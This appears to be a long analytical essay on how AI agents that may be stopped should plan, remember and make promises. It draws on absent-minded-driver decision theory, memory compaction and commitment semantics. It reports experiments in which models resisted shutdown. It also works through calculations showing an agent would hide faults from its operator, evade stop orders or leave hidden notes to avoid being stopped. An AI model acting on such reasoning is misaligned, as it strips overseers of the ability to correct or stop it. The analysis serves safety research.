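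At that point nobody had asked the models to allow the shutdown. When the user told them to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting, o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time and Grok 4 resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the user told it to put shutdown above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues also found that putting the instruction in the system prompt, which is meant to take precedence over the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist.

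A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the models stopped resisting. This suggests that they had misunderstood their instructions and were not protecting unfinished work, since the explanation did not reduce the loss from leaving the problems unsolved. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That counts against a drive for self-preservation, although the replacement could also have taken over the problems, which would have reduced the loss from stopping.

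Thorstad adds that solving maths problems involves no serious harm and that one study of one task can't support broad conclusions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) could widen the evidence, because it turns any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation. To test the calculations in this section, researchers would also have to measure how an agent plans around the risk of being stopped. They could tell the agent the chance that its session will end after each step, vary that chance, and record whether the agent chose shorter jobs, saved partial results or left notes for a successor. An agent that did these things without interfering with the off-switch would be responding to the risk in the way its operators want.

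### Adopting a plan to stop when told

An agent that evaluates its acts afresh cannot solve the problem by planning to stop and hand over whenever its operator says so. Suppose it has prepared, and there is a 0.15 chance that the operator will tell it to stop before it knows the conditions. If the instruction comes and the agent writes a note and stops, what remains is worth 0.6 × 5.6 − 0.2 = 3.16. If it carries on despite the instruction, and can get away with it, what remains is worth 5.6. It will therefore carry on, whatever it planned.

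A resolute agent will stop when told to, but its plan covers only the decision whether to obey. *Human Control* (2023) separates that decision from an earlier one that can influence whether the human asks. Since the agent loses 2.44 if the operator tells it to stop, it would give up as much as 0.15 × 2.44, or about 0.37, to make sure the operator never does. It might, for example, hide a fault that would worry the operator, and this would not break its plan.

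The agent could add a promise not to influence the operator, but plan-based evaluation would not favor doing so. If hiding the fault lowers the payoff by 0.1, the plan that includes hiding it is worth about 3.50 when evaluated at the start, and the plan without it about 3.23. The agent would need some other reason to prefer openness, and that reason, not plan-based evaluation, would explain the promise.

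Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain in the task, however large, can outweigh it. The agent then obeys whether disobeying would bring 2.44 or 244, but the priority need not settle the earlier decision. On a simple version of the ranking, stopping when told to stop and carrying on when told nothing both count as full obedience, so the value of the task breaks the tie and the agent still prefers not to be told to stop.

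Improving the handover helps more because it changes the outcomes. If a successor were certain to finish the job and writing the note took no time or effort, the agent would lose nothing by stopping. It would have no reason to resist or to hide faults, and it could evaluate its acts one at a time. But this works only when the operator wants the job finished, not when the operator stops the agent because the job itself is harmful. In that case, an agent that still values the job has a reason to resist the instruction to stop and to leave a note where the operator won't find it.

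## Plans made by an agent that forgets or is restarted

An operator who stops an AI agent often starts it again later, and the restarted agent may know little about what it did or intended before. An agent that runs without interruption can also lose the early part of its record during a long task. The proof that ranking acts and ranking plans lead to the same choice assumes perfect memory. An agent that forgets can therefore choose differently depending on whether it ranks acts or plans, even when its preferences are stable and nobody is trying to predict what it will do.

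### Why backward induction needs perfect recall

In game theory, an information set is a group of situations that an agent cannot tell apart, so a plan has to give the same instruction for all of them. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define an agent as having perfect recall if any two situations it cannot tell apart were reached through the same sequence of information sets, with the same action taken at each.

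Some kinds of forgetting only lower the value of the best plan. Suppose that in the job example the agent learns whether conditions are good, but forgets before it chooses whether to finish. It can no longer plan to finish only in good conditions, so its best plan is to prepare and finish regardless, which is worth 3.2 instead of 3.6. Backward induction gives the same result. At the last choice the agent's credence in good conditions is 0.8, so finishing is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−2) = 5.2, and preparing is worth 5.2 − 2 = 3.2.

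Backward induction fails when the agent forgets its own earlier actions. Suppose an agent saves a file in one of two folders, forgets which, and later has time to search only one. Finding the file in the left folder is worth 1, finding it in the right folder is worth 2, and searching the wrong folder is worth 0. The best plan is to save the file in the right folder and search there. Backward induction has to start with the last choice, which is where to search. But the value of searching the left folder depends on how likely the agent is to have saved the file there, and backward induction has not yet worked out where the agent would save it.

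An agent that expects to search the left folder should save the file there, and an agent that thinks it saved the file there should search there. Changing either choice alone would make things worse, so the agent can get stuck with a payoff of 1. Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem of this form to show that an agent that checks one act at a time can keep an inferior plan. This cannot happen to an agent with perfect recall. If no change to a single instruction would improve its plan at any point it might reach, the plan is the best one.

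### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, a driver sits in a bar late at night and plans his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he takes neither, he will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he will not remember passing the first. He knows this, but has no way to keep count of the exits.

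Always leaving the highway gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by letting chance decide afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, the plan is worth

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing helps only because the driver can face the same information set twice on one trip. Isbell proved in 1957 that an agent who never does so can always do as well with a plan that doesn't randomize.

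Now the driver reaches an exit. If he follows the plan, 300 trips will take him to the first exit 300 times and to the second 200 times, so it seems reasonable for him to have a credence of 300/500 = 0.6 that he is at the first. Suppose he reconsiders and picks a new probability p for this exit and any later one. From the second exit onwards, his prospects are worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p, so the new probability is worth

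0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 would give 1.6. The driver seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he always knew that he would reach an exit and his preferences are the same as before. Yet if he continued with probability 1/3 at both exits, he would average only V(1/3) = 1.

He could look for a probability of leaving that he would not want to change when he reached an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein find only one, 5/9. The expected payoff of that plan is about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

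### Holding the other exit fixed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. He should therefore compare leaving with continuing, assuming that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit.

| Choice at this exit | If it is the first (credence 0.6) | If it is the second (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
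|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Both choices are worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from his plan. In the calculation that favoured 1/3, the new probability affected a later exit but not an earlier one. The calculation used a credence of 0.6 that he is at the first exit, which is right only for a driver who has been continuing with probability 2/3. If he always continued with probability 1/3, he would be at the first exit on three quarters of his visits to an exit.

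Oddly, the driver still values his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches an exit. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) observe that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) similarly argues that the driver's evaluation of the plan is inconsistent over time, but that he only seems to be in danger of abandoning it.

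Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent following the best plan never gains by changing one choice while holding the others fixed. But in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they doubt that this is the only correct way to reason. They ask why a driver who changes his mind should treat it as a one-time event that is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. The question is even harder to dismiss when the driver is a computer program that runs the same code at both exits.

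They also imagine a driver who consults a program at each exit and may replace it with one that continues with a different probability from then on. This driver controls what happens at a later exit, so he can't treat it as fixed. If he believes that he kept the program at any earlier exit, he expects a payoff of 1.8 from switching to a program that continues with probability 1/3, compared with 1.6 from keeping the original. But a driver who always replaced the program at the first opportunity would know that he was at the first exit whenever he had the choice. His best replacement would then continue with probability 2/3, the same as the original program.

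### Which credences to use

The figure of 0.6 comes from counting visits to exits. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider another rule reasonable, in which the driver divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits he reaches on it. Under the plan, a trip has a 1/3 chance of ending at the first exit and a 2/3 chance of reaching both, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

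Whether this helps depends on what the driver assumes about the other exit. The table shows what he should do under each combination. In the last column, his credences also change with the probability he considers.

| Rule for credences | Other exit's choice fixed at 2/3 | Same probability at both exits |
|---|---|---|
| Count visits | Leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6, so keep to the plan | Continue with probability 0.53 |
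| Divide each trip | Continuing is worth 1.67 and leaving 1.33, so depart from the plan | Continue with probability 2/3, as planned |

The 0.53 comes from maximising the average payoff per visit to an exit, (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p). The driver gets only one payoff per trip, but this average counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits. Splitting each trip's weight between the exits it reaches removes the double counting, and the plan is then worth 4/3 at an exit, as it was in the bar.

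Piccione and Rubinstein offer a reason not to divide trips. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the driver's road has one exit or two, and he always continues. At each exit someone offers him a bet that pays 1.10 dollars if the road has one exit and loses 1 dollar if it has two. A driver who divides trips thinks the chances are even, so he accepts. But on the road with two exits he accepts twice, so on average he loses 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.45 dollars. This is a good objection to a driver who treats each acceptance as independent of the other, but a driver who realised that he would make the same choice both times would refuse the bet.

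The bet shows that a rule for credences has to fit the driver's assumption about what else he will do, but it does not settle which credences are right. Two of the four combinations of rule and assumption keep him to the best plan, for different reasons.

### Keeping to the best plan and finding it

An act-based driver who holds his choice at the other exit fixed has no reason to abandon the best plan, but he would not necessarily find it. At an exit he is indifferent between leaving and continuing, so leaving for certain looks as good to him as continuing with probability 2/3. Only comparing whole plans gives him a reason to use 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage.

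The absent-minded driver doesn't have to remember the plan he made in the bar, as long as he remembers the map and the payoffs. He can work out the same plan again at each exit, much as an updateless agent would.

In larger problems this may take too much computation. The value of a forgetful agent's plan is a polynomial in the probabilities of its acts, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They look instead for plans that pass the test of holding other choices fixed. Such a plan is roughly like the top of a hill, where no small step leads upwards but there may be a higher hill elsewhere. Using the left folder twice is a plan of this kind.

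Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 test problems, some about agents that cannot tell a simulated test from real use and others about systems that must forget private information. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best plan, finished only the tiny problems. Regret matching methods, which give more weight to acts that would have done better so far, found acceptable plans faster than standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and the plans were at least as good. This makes planning for forgetful agents more practical, but it can't guarantee that an agent will choose the right folder.

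### Language models that lose their place

A language model keeps no record of one request when it processes the next. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that the model will not recall an earlier commitment unless the relevant text is put back into its input. In an AI agent, this is done by the scaffold, the software that connects the model to memory and tools. The text that the model can process at one time is its context window, which serves as its working memory. When the window fills up, many scaffolds "compact" it by replacing the conversation with a summary.

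Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, describes asking an agent whether its context had been compacted, just after its scaffold had compacted it. The agent said no. It could describe the summary in its window, but said it was a briefing received at the start of the conversation. When Waites added a count of past compactions to its input, the agent answered correctly. The test was informal, but the mistake is understandable because compaction removes the agent's evidence of what its context used to contain.

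An agent can face the driver's problem. Suppose an operator schedules it to run on two nights with identical instructions. Publishing a report on the first night releases an unchecked draft, worth 0, and publishing on the second releases the corrected version, worth 4. If the agent never publishes, last month's report stays in place, worth 1. Without memory, the agent's best policy is to publish with probability 1/3 each night, which has an expected value of 4/3. If the scaffold includes the run number in the instructions, the agent can publish on the second night and get 4. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids by assumption, but an operator can usually provide one. The run number would also keep an agent from restarting its clock by mistake when it estimates its risk of being stopped.

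Parallel instances have a similar difficulty even if each remembers everything that has happened to it. Suppose two instances with identical instructions must divide two tasks without communicating, and they succeed only if they choose different tasks. Any fixed rule sends both to the same task. If each chooses at random, they succeed half the time, and if they are given different numbers and choose tasks by number, they always succeed. Tewolde and colleagues explain that a team with limited communication can be modelled as a single player with imperfect recall, because each member acts without some of what the others know.

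### What a written plan carries across a reset

If the scaffold saves a plan and gives it to the next run, the plan survives the reset, but the reasons for it may not. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an officer who can see a battlefield but can't explain the enemy's position to the artillery. He can still send a message about whether to fire. In the job example, the agent that forgets the conditions could likewise leave itself a one-word note, "finish" or "drop", which would raise the value of its best plan from 3.2 back to 3.6.

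A run that finds only the note "finish" can't tell when to stop following it, because it doesn't know which conditions the decision depended on. Bratman's traveller keeps his Sunday flight without reopening the question, but he remembers why he chose it, so he can recognise news that matters.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a way to measure such losses in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*. They distinguish the value available in an agent's history, the value its stored memory retains, and the value a particular reader obtains from that memory. In their example, the next run has to continue three linked projects. Quince can reuse earlier work if that work is complete, Rue can reuse an audit if its receipt is valid, and Verbena can release a joint result only if both conditions hold. Each condition has an independent 1/2 chance of holding. A wrong decision loses 1/4 on Quince, 1/4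 on Rue and 1/2 on Verbena. The last column describes a reader that assumes neither condition holds unless it has both facts.

| What the next run has | Lowest possible expected loss | Expected loss with this reader |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Whether Quince's work is complete | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Both facts | 0 | 0 |

A note that covers only Quince retains 1/8 of value, but this reader gets nothing from it. If the run can also recover Rue's receipt from an archive, it avoids the entire loss of 3/8.

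Suppose it does so and then receives notice that the receipt is no longer valid. Following the old plan now loses 1/4 on average. Correcting only the entry for the receipt removes the loss. Clearing both entries still loses 1/8, because half the time the run repeats work on Quince that was already complete. Making the smaller correction requires knowing which instructions depended on the receipt, so a good handover note should connect each instruction to its reason. It doesn't have to copy all the evidence, since Lin and colleagues show that a pointer can make evidence easier to recover even if the pointer contains no information about the answer.

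They also compared memory methods on 3,075 questions from three benchmarks. Saved memory and recovered evidence each helped, and the methods ranked differently depending on the task. Lin and most of the co-authors work at MemTensor, which develops memory systems for AI. Answering questions about past interactions is an easier test than keeping a commitment, because the question prompts the agent to look for what it needs.

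An agent can recall a commitment when asked about it and still act without retrieving it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) proposes two scores for this. The weaker score is the share of time periods in which every part of an agent's identity, such as its role, goals and constraints, is active at some step. The stronger score is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step. Suppose a travel-booking agent has stored a goal of cutting costs and a promise not to cancel a hotel before Friday. If it retrieves the promise only when the customer mentions the hotel, and the goal only when it looks for savings, it could cancel the hotel on Wednesday. It would have a perfect weaker score but a stronger score of zero.

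Perrier and Bennett show that the scores can diverge, but not how often they do in practice. That possibility alone makes recall questions a poor test of whether an agent will keep to its plans.

Waites recommends "pinning" important documents, so that the scaffold copies them word for word through every compaction. He describes a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. A summary may keep the sport but omit the gambling problem, leading the chatbot to offer betting tips. Pinning a commitment ensures that it is in the context window at each decision, though it takes up space there and doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

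### Runs that do not trust each other

Even a good system of notes is useless if each run expects the others to ignore it. Suppose, for illustration, that writing careful notes subtracts 1 from the value of the work, looking for and checking the previous run's notes also subtracts 1, and good notes add 5 if the next run reads them. Every run aims to maximize the same total value.

| | Next run looks for notes | Next run starts afresh |
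|---|---|---|
| This run writes notes | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 | −1 |
| This run writes nothing | −1 | 0 |

If no run writes notes and no run looks for them, every handover is worth 0. A run that started either writing notes or looking for them on its own would lose 1. Each run therefore chooses well given what it correctly expects of the others, but they all get 0 when they could have had 3.

Only considerable distrust keeps the runs in this trap, since writing notes is worthwhile if a run's credence that the next one will look for them is above 1/5. The trap also depends on the next run being unable to see at once whether there are notes. If it could, it would read any that were there, and the earlier run would have a reason to write them. A scaffold that puts the notes at the top of the next run's instructions removes the problem.

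Distrust of later runs can keep a bad routine in place even if every run can see what the earlier ones did. Suppose the present routine yields 2 per run, a better one would yield 3, and each run discounts later results by a factor of 0.9 per run. Each run expects that if it abandons the present routine, all later runs will achieve nothing. Keeping the routine is then worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and changing it is worth 3. So no run changes it, although the better routine would be worth 30 if every run adopted it.

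The agent never tests this expectation in any run. But if it found the old routine broken in a later run, it would have no reason to respond by achieving nothing, because it would still want good results. The bad routine lasts only if the agent would respond in this self-defeating way in later runs, or if it wrongly believes in earlier runs that it would.

Holding other choices fixed kept the driver to his best plan, but here it keeps the runs in a bad arrangement. If a run expects the others to reason as it does, because they have the same learned parameters and instructions, it could instead compare all runs using notes, worth 3 per handover, with none using them. The operator can help by instructing every run to read the notes at the start and update them before finishing. Once each run expects the others to comply, complying is also the best choice under act-based evaluation. Someone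 still has to compare whole arrangements to choose the instruction.

### Which agent made the commitment

Suppose an AI agent commits on Monday not to release new software before a review on Friday. On Tuesday its scaffold compacts the conversation. On Wednesday the operator replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and on Thursday two instances work on the software in parallel. Whether either instance is committed to waiting depends on what "the agent" refers to.

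If it refers to the instance, the commitment ended with Monday's run. This fits Hedden's view that rational requirements apply to an agent at a moment. Thursday's instances may have good reasons to wait, but they would be following a predecessor's instruction rather than keeping their own commitment.

If it refers to the model, the commitment also covers the thousands of agents that the same model may run for other users, whose software has nothing to do with the undertaking. The model's parameters also hold no record of the commitment, because Monday's conversation doesn't change them. Training can give a model a general tendency to honour undertakings that appear in its context, but an undertaking made in one conversation has to be stored outside the parameters.

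That leaves the deployed system, which consists of the model, the scaffold, the stored memory and the rules for starting new runs. It can record the undertaking, show it to every instance and block the release until Friday whatever an instance decides. It can also keep the record when the operator changes the model, although the new model may interpret the record differently. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar reading of imperfect recall, which they credit to Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members have the same interests but act at different times on the instructions they receive.

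Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that agents built on language models struggle to meet any standard test of identity, because small changes in wording or random variation can alter how they behave. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat such a system as a person with a continuing character, but keeping Monday's undertaking requires much less. The record has to reach whichever instance is about to release the software, and that instance or the scaffold has to act on it. Engineers can test both by rewording the record, compacting the context and replacing the model, then checking whether the release is still held.

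The deployed system therefore seems the best candidate for holding the commitment, even though an instance makes each choice. However, the operator controls parts of that system. If the operator deletes the record on Wednesday, Thursday's instances will have no plan to follow, even if they reliably follow any plan they are given.

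## What an agent that may be stopped can promise to others

Someone who relies on an AI agent's promise usually can't see its plans and has no say in whether its operator will let it finish. They need to know how likely the agent is to achieve the result, and whether it will keep working towards it if a more attractive task comes up. An agent that may be stopped can't honestly guarantee the result, so it has to promise something else.

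### Promising a course of action

Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, propose that an agent should make promises about its own actions, which it controls, rather than about their results. The agent promises to follow a policy that has at least a stated probability of bringing about a given state by a given time. It keeps its promise by following such a policy, even if bad luck prevents the result. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, compare this with what a surgeon promises a patient. The surgeon may still have done what the patient trusted them to do if the operation fails, or if they find a more urgent problem and treat that instead.

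Formally, a promise consists of a set Φ of acceptable states, a time T and a probability ρ. An agent that makes this promise in state s₀ must follow a policy π for which

P(the state at time T is in Φ | s₀, π) ≥ ρ

If no policy satisfies this condition, the agent should not make the promise. If several do, it may choose the one it likes best.

Earlier researchers also attached probabilities to commitments, but they treated those probabilities as forecasts of what the agent's current plan would achieve. The agent could still adopt another plan and announce a lower probability. Under the new definition, the agent may follow only policies that achieve the promised outcome with at least the probability it has given.

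The recipient of a promise plans around the probability that the agent will keep it. In Durfee and Singh's example, an agent can promise a user an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. If the agent makes the one-minute promise, the user's best choice is to start the analysis herself as a backup.

### A robot that promises to open a gate

In the main experiment in Zhang, Durfee and colleagues' *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* (2016), a simulated robot can use either of two switches to open a gate for a user in another area. One switch works with probability 0.7 at each step and the other with probability 0.5. Enemy forces may approach the more reliable switch, so at each step there is a 0.2 chance that the robot's reward for standing there falls by 3. The other switch stays safe. The robot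 and the user cannot communicate once the mission begins, so the user must rely on one promise made beforehand to decide whether to wait at the gate or take a detour.

The researchers compared three ways for the robot to plan. It could work out in advance what to do after everything it might learn, settle on one plan based on average rewards and never change it, or start with that plan and revise it as it learned more. For a five-step mission, they tested promised probabilities at intervals of 0.02 and looked for the promise that was best for the robot and the user together. With all three methods, the best promise was to open the gate by step 4. The best probability to promise was 0.62 when the robot planned in advance for everything it might learn, and 0.5 with the other two methods.

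Planning for everything soon took too much computation as missions grew longer, so revising the plan was a practical compromise. In another test, a simulated rover collected rocks after promising to leave the area on time. On the largest problem, a 7-by-7 grid with eight rocks and 49 steps, the rover scored 53.58 by revising its plan and 28 by sticking to it. Revising took 55 seconds of computation instead of 8.

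### Why the agent cannot check its acts one at a time

Zhang and colleagues also describe a robot that can go to either of two places. It has promised to go to the first with probability at least 0.5, but gets a higher reward at the second. Its best policy is to go to each with probability 0.5. Going to the second place on any single trip is consistent with the promise, so a robot that checked only whether its present act was allowed would go there every time and break its promise.

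Checking acts one at a time can also be too strict. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) gives the example of an agent that promises to reach a certain state within two steps with probability 0.8. For illustration, suppose its first step is equally likely to lead to a good position, from which it is sure to succeed, or a bad one, from which its best plan succeeds with probability 0.6. The agent can make the promise, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it lands in the bad position, its chance of success falls to 0.6 at best, but it has not broken its promise.

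The agent must then keep its promise of a 0.6 probability of success. Zhang and colleagues require a revised plan to be at least as likely to succeed, from the agent's current position, as the plan it replaces. The agent can always satisfy this rule by carrying on with the old plan. Averaged over all the positions it might have reached, the probability of success never falls below the one it promised.

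The 2016 experiments used a weaker rule, under which an agent could revise its plan if the new plan, combined with the acts already taken, satisfied the promise when evaluated from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues later acknowledged that a dishonest agent could exploit this rule in some cases. Suppose an agent promises success with probability 0.5, and chance then sends it left or right with equal probability. If it goes left, it adopts the plan "do nothing on the left, and guarantee success on the right". This plan is allowed because, evaluated from the beginning, it has a 0.5 chance of success. If it goes right, it adopts the mirror-image plan, which is also allowed, so it does nothing in either case and never succeeds.

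The agent's mistake here is to evaluate plans as if it had learned nothing, but use what it has learned to choose one. An updateless agent would not make this mistake, because it would follow the same policy whatever the outcome of the chance event.

### Changing course without breaking a promise

An agent under the corrected rule can still make good use of what it learns. In a test problem from 2017, an agent moves between states A and B and must be certain to end in A. One action gives a reward of 2 in A and 3 in B. Another gives an unknown reward, which may be 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B. With 13 steps, the best plan that ignored what the agent learned could fall short of the ideal by up to 22. An agent that tried the unknown action in both states, repeated whatever gave the highest reward and returned to A in time fell short by at most 5.

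A promise can also let the agent change its mind. In a variant of the gate problem, Durfee and Singh give the robot one reliable switch and a 50 per cent chance of learning early that the area around the switch is dangerous. If the area is safe, going to the switch is worth 1.01 to the robot. If it is dangerous, going is worth −5.01 and staying away is worth −0.81. The user gains 3 if the gate opens.

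If the robot promises to open the gate for certain, it averages −2 and the total is 1. If it promises a probability of 0.5, it can keep the promise by going to the switch only when the area is safe. It then averages 0.1, the user averages 1.5 and the total is 1.6. Here the 0.5 is the chance that the robot will decide the job is worth doing, not the chance that the equipment will work. The robot would go to a safe switch anyway, so its promise is closer to a forecast than to a constraint, though it still gives the user information.

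### Adding the risk of being stopped

None of these experiments includes an operator who may stop the agent, but the definition can cover that case. Suppose a job takes ten steps, the agent has a 0.95 chance of getting through each without being stopped, and finished work has a 0.9 chance of being good enough. The most the agent can promise depends on what happens after a stop.

| After a stop | Chance that someone completes the ten steps | Highest honest promise |
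|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 0.54 |
| A successor takes over with probability 0.8 and is never stopped | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.8 ≈ 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Each successor takes over with probability 0.8 and runs the same risk | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 | 0.81 |

The table assumes that a successor loses no time and does the work equally well, which requires a good handover.

The difference between a 0.54 and a 0.83 probability of delivery can determine whether anyone should rely on the agent. For example, a customer might value doing the job herself at 5, while relying on the agent gets her 10 if it delivers and loses her 5 if it does not. If p is the probability of delivery, relying on the agent is worth 15p − 5 on average, so she should do so only if p is above 2/3. If an agent with no successor failed to account for the chance of being stopped and told her 0.9 instead of 0.54, she would rely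 on it and get about 3.1 on average, rather than the 5 she would get by doing the job herself.

The probability of success also changes during the job. If the agent with no successor is still running after five steps, its plan succeeds with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.9, or about 0.70. Under the corrected rule, it must keep to this higher figure and may not reduce its effort to let its chance of success fall back to 0.54, because the promise already allowed for the cases in which someone stopped it early.

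If the agent does not know the risk, what it can promise depends on how cautious the promise is meant to be. Suppose it thinks its chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.90. If it averages the two cases, it can promise 0.43. Under the 2017 definition, a promise must hold in every model of the situation that the agent considers possible, so the agent can promise only 0.31. The stricter definition suits a recipient who does not trust the agent's estimate of its own risk.

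Promises to keep something going are harder to use than promises to achieve something. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, study what a recipient should assume when a promise gives a probability for only one time. If an agent has promised to open a door by noon, the recipient can plan as if it will stay closed until noon. Under the paper's assumptions, this caution can lose her at most the difference in value between having the door open throughout and never having it open. They prove that no such limit exists for a promise to keep an open door open.

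An agent that may be stopped is especially likely to run into this problem when it offers a continuing service, such as monitoring a server. Suppose two agents each have a 0.6 chance of still running at step 10. The first faces all its risk at the first step, and the second has a 0.95 chance of surviving each step. A user who needs the service for five steps has a 0.6 chance of getting it from the first agent and a 0.77 chance from the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding selected details to such promises. For a service that may be interrupted, the most useful detail is probably the hazard at each step.

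### When overseers order a stop

An agent that stops when told to still keeps its promise if its policy included stopping and the probability it gave took account of that risk. The definition alone does not ensure that the policy includes stopping, because it accepts any policy with a high enough chance of success, including one that disables the off-switch. If the agent in the table promised 0.9, it could keep the promise only by removing the risk of a stop. When an agent calculates what it can promise, it should therefore consider only policies under which it obeys its overseers.

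An agent can still face a conflict if it promised too much, perhaps because it did not know that anyone might stop it. Durfee and Singh consider a related problem unsolved, in which an agent learns that its actions have different effects than it expected and may find that no plan will keep its promise. An agent that learns only that its rewards are different can always carry out its original plan. Zhang and colleagues deal with the problem of different effects when the agent had listed the possible models of its environment beforehand, but an unforeseen order to stop would not be on that list.

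The agent's promise does not oblige it to resist the order. It had no authority to promise the customer that its operator would keep it running, just as an employee cannot promise that the company will never reassign them. The customer may have a fair complaint, but it is against the operator, who let the agent deal with her and can compensate her.

The agent mainly owes the customer in the example a warning. Zhang and colleagues mention a convention that an agent should tell those who depend on it when it finds that it will not keep a commitment. A stopped agent can't send the message, so the scaffold has to send it. Early notice can help the customer a good deal. If it let her still do half of her own work after a stop, she would have less to lose by relying on the agent.

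A successor poses a different difficulty because it never accepted the promise. For the first agent, the 0.8 chance that another will take over is a fact about someone else's behaviour. Under the distinction between forecasts and constraints, the first agent can therefore promise 0.54 and forecast 0.83. The operator can turn the forecast into a promise by instructing every successor to continue the work. The promise is then made by the deployed system, which was also the best candidate for holding a commitment through a reset. A successor may have good reason to refuse if it has other instructions or finds the job harmful, so the system's promise should also allow for refusal.

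### Naming the exceptions

Instead of giving a probability, the agent could promise to deliver unless certain things happen. Durfee and Singh point out that exceptions can make a promise worthless, as when an agent promises to do something unless a better goal comes along. Listing every exception is also impractical. The 2023 paper adds that the recipient usually can't observe whether the exceptions apply or predict how likely they are, and recommends summarising them in one probability.

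A stop by the operator seems to deserve separate treatment because it is easy to define, the operator can record it, and the recipient may know more about it than the agent does. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of delivering if it isn't stopped, and a probability of about 0.4 of being stopped. If the operator has assured a customer that the agent will run until Friday, she should expect delivery with probability 0.9, but she can't work that out if the agent has told her only the combined figure of 0.54. She can if the agent promises "0.9 unless my operator stops me, which has a probability of about 0.4". An agent exposed to this risk could not honestly make an unconditional promise, which would also leave out both figures.

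The exception should not cover stops that the agent brought about to escape the job. Otherwise, an agent that regretted its promise could provoke its operator into stopping it, for instance by misbehaving, and then claim to be excused.

### Whether penalties and reputation do the same work

A defender of act-based evaluation can say that this machinery is unnecessary. If breaking a promise leads to a fine or the loss of future business, the agent can count these among the consequences of its acts and choose the best act. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser designed contracts of this kind, which let an agent withdraw by paying a penalty set in advance.

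In the gate problem with one switch, a penalty works well. When the area is dangerous, going to the switch is worth 4.2 less to the robot than staying away. With a penalty of 3 for leaving the gate closed, equal to the user's loss, the robot would stay away when the area is dangerous and go when it is safe, as it does under the promise of 0.5. Durfee and Singh object that the user can't see the robot's reasons, so she would be compensated without knowing how likely the gate was to open. This is a good objection to relying on the penalty alone, but the robot could also tell her the probability.

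Penalties are less effective at deterring an agent that may be stopped before they fall. Suppose an agent would gain 5 now by breaking a promise and be penalized ten steps later. If it has a 0.95 chance of surviving each step, it has a 0.60 chance of still running when the penalty falls, so a penalty of 6 amounts to an expected loss of only 3.6. The penalty would have to exceed about 8.4 to deter the agent. A good reputation is also worth less to an agent that is less likely to survive. If it brings the agent 1 at every later step for as long as the agent runs, it is worth 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. With a survival probability of 0.8 it is worth 4, and for an agent that knows it will be shut down after this job it is worth nothing.

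One remedy is to pay the agent on delivery instead of penalising it later. Another is to make the operator liable, since the operator will usually still be there after the agent is stopped. The operator then has an ordinary act-based reason to deploy agents that keep their promises. If the agent cares about its operator's losses, it also has a reason to keep its promises, even just before it is shut down.

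But an agent that cares about those losses may also try harder to avoid being stopped. In the earlier example, an agent that had prepared a job and faced a 0.15 risk of shutdown would give up as much as 0.84 to remove the risk. If its operator also owed a penalty of 10 whenever a stop prevented delivery, that figure would rise to 2.34. The penalty might also make the operator hesitate to stop an agent that was doing harm. It should therefore apply when the agent departs from its promised policy, not whenever the agent fails to deliver.

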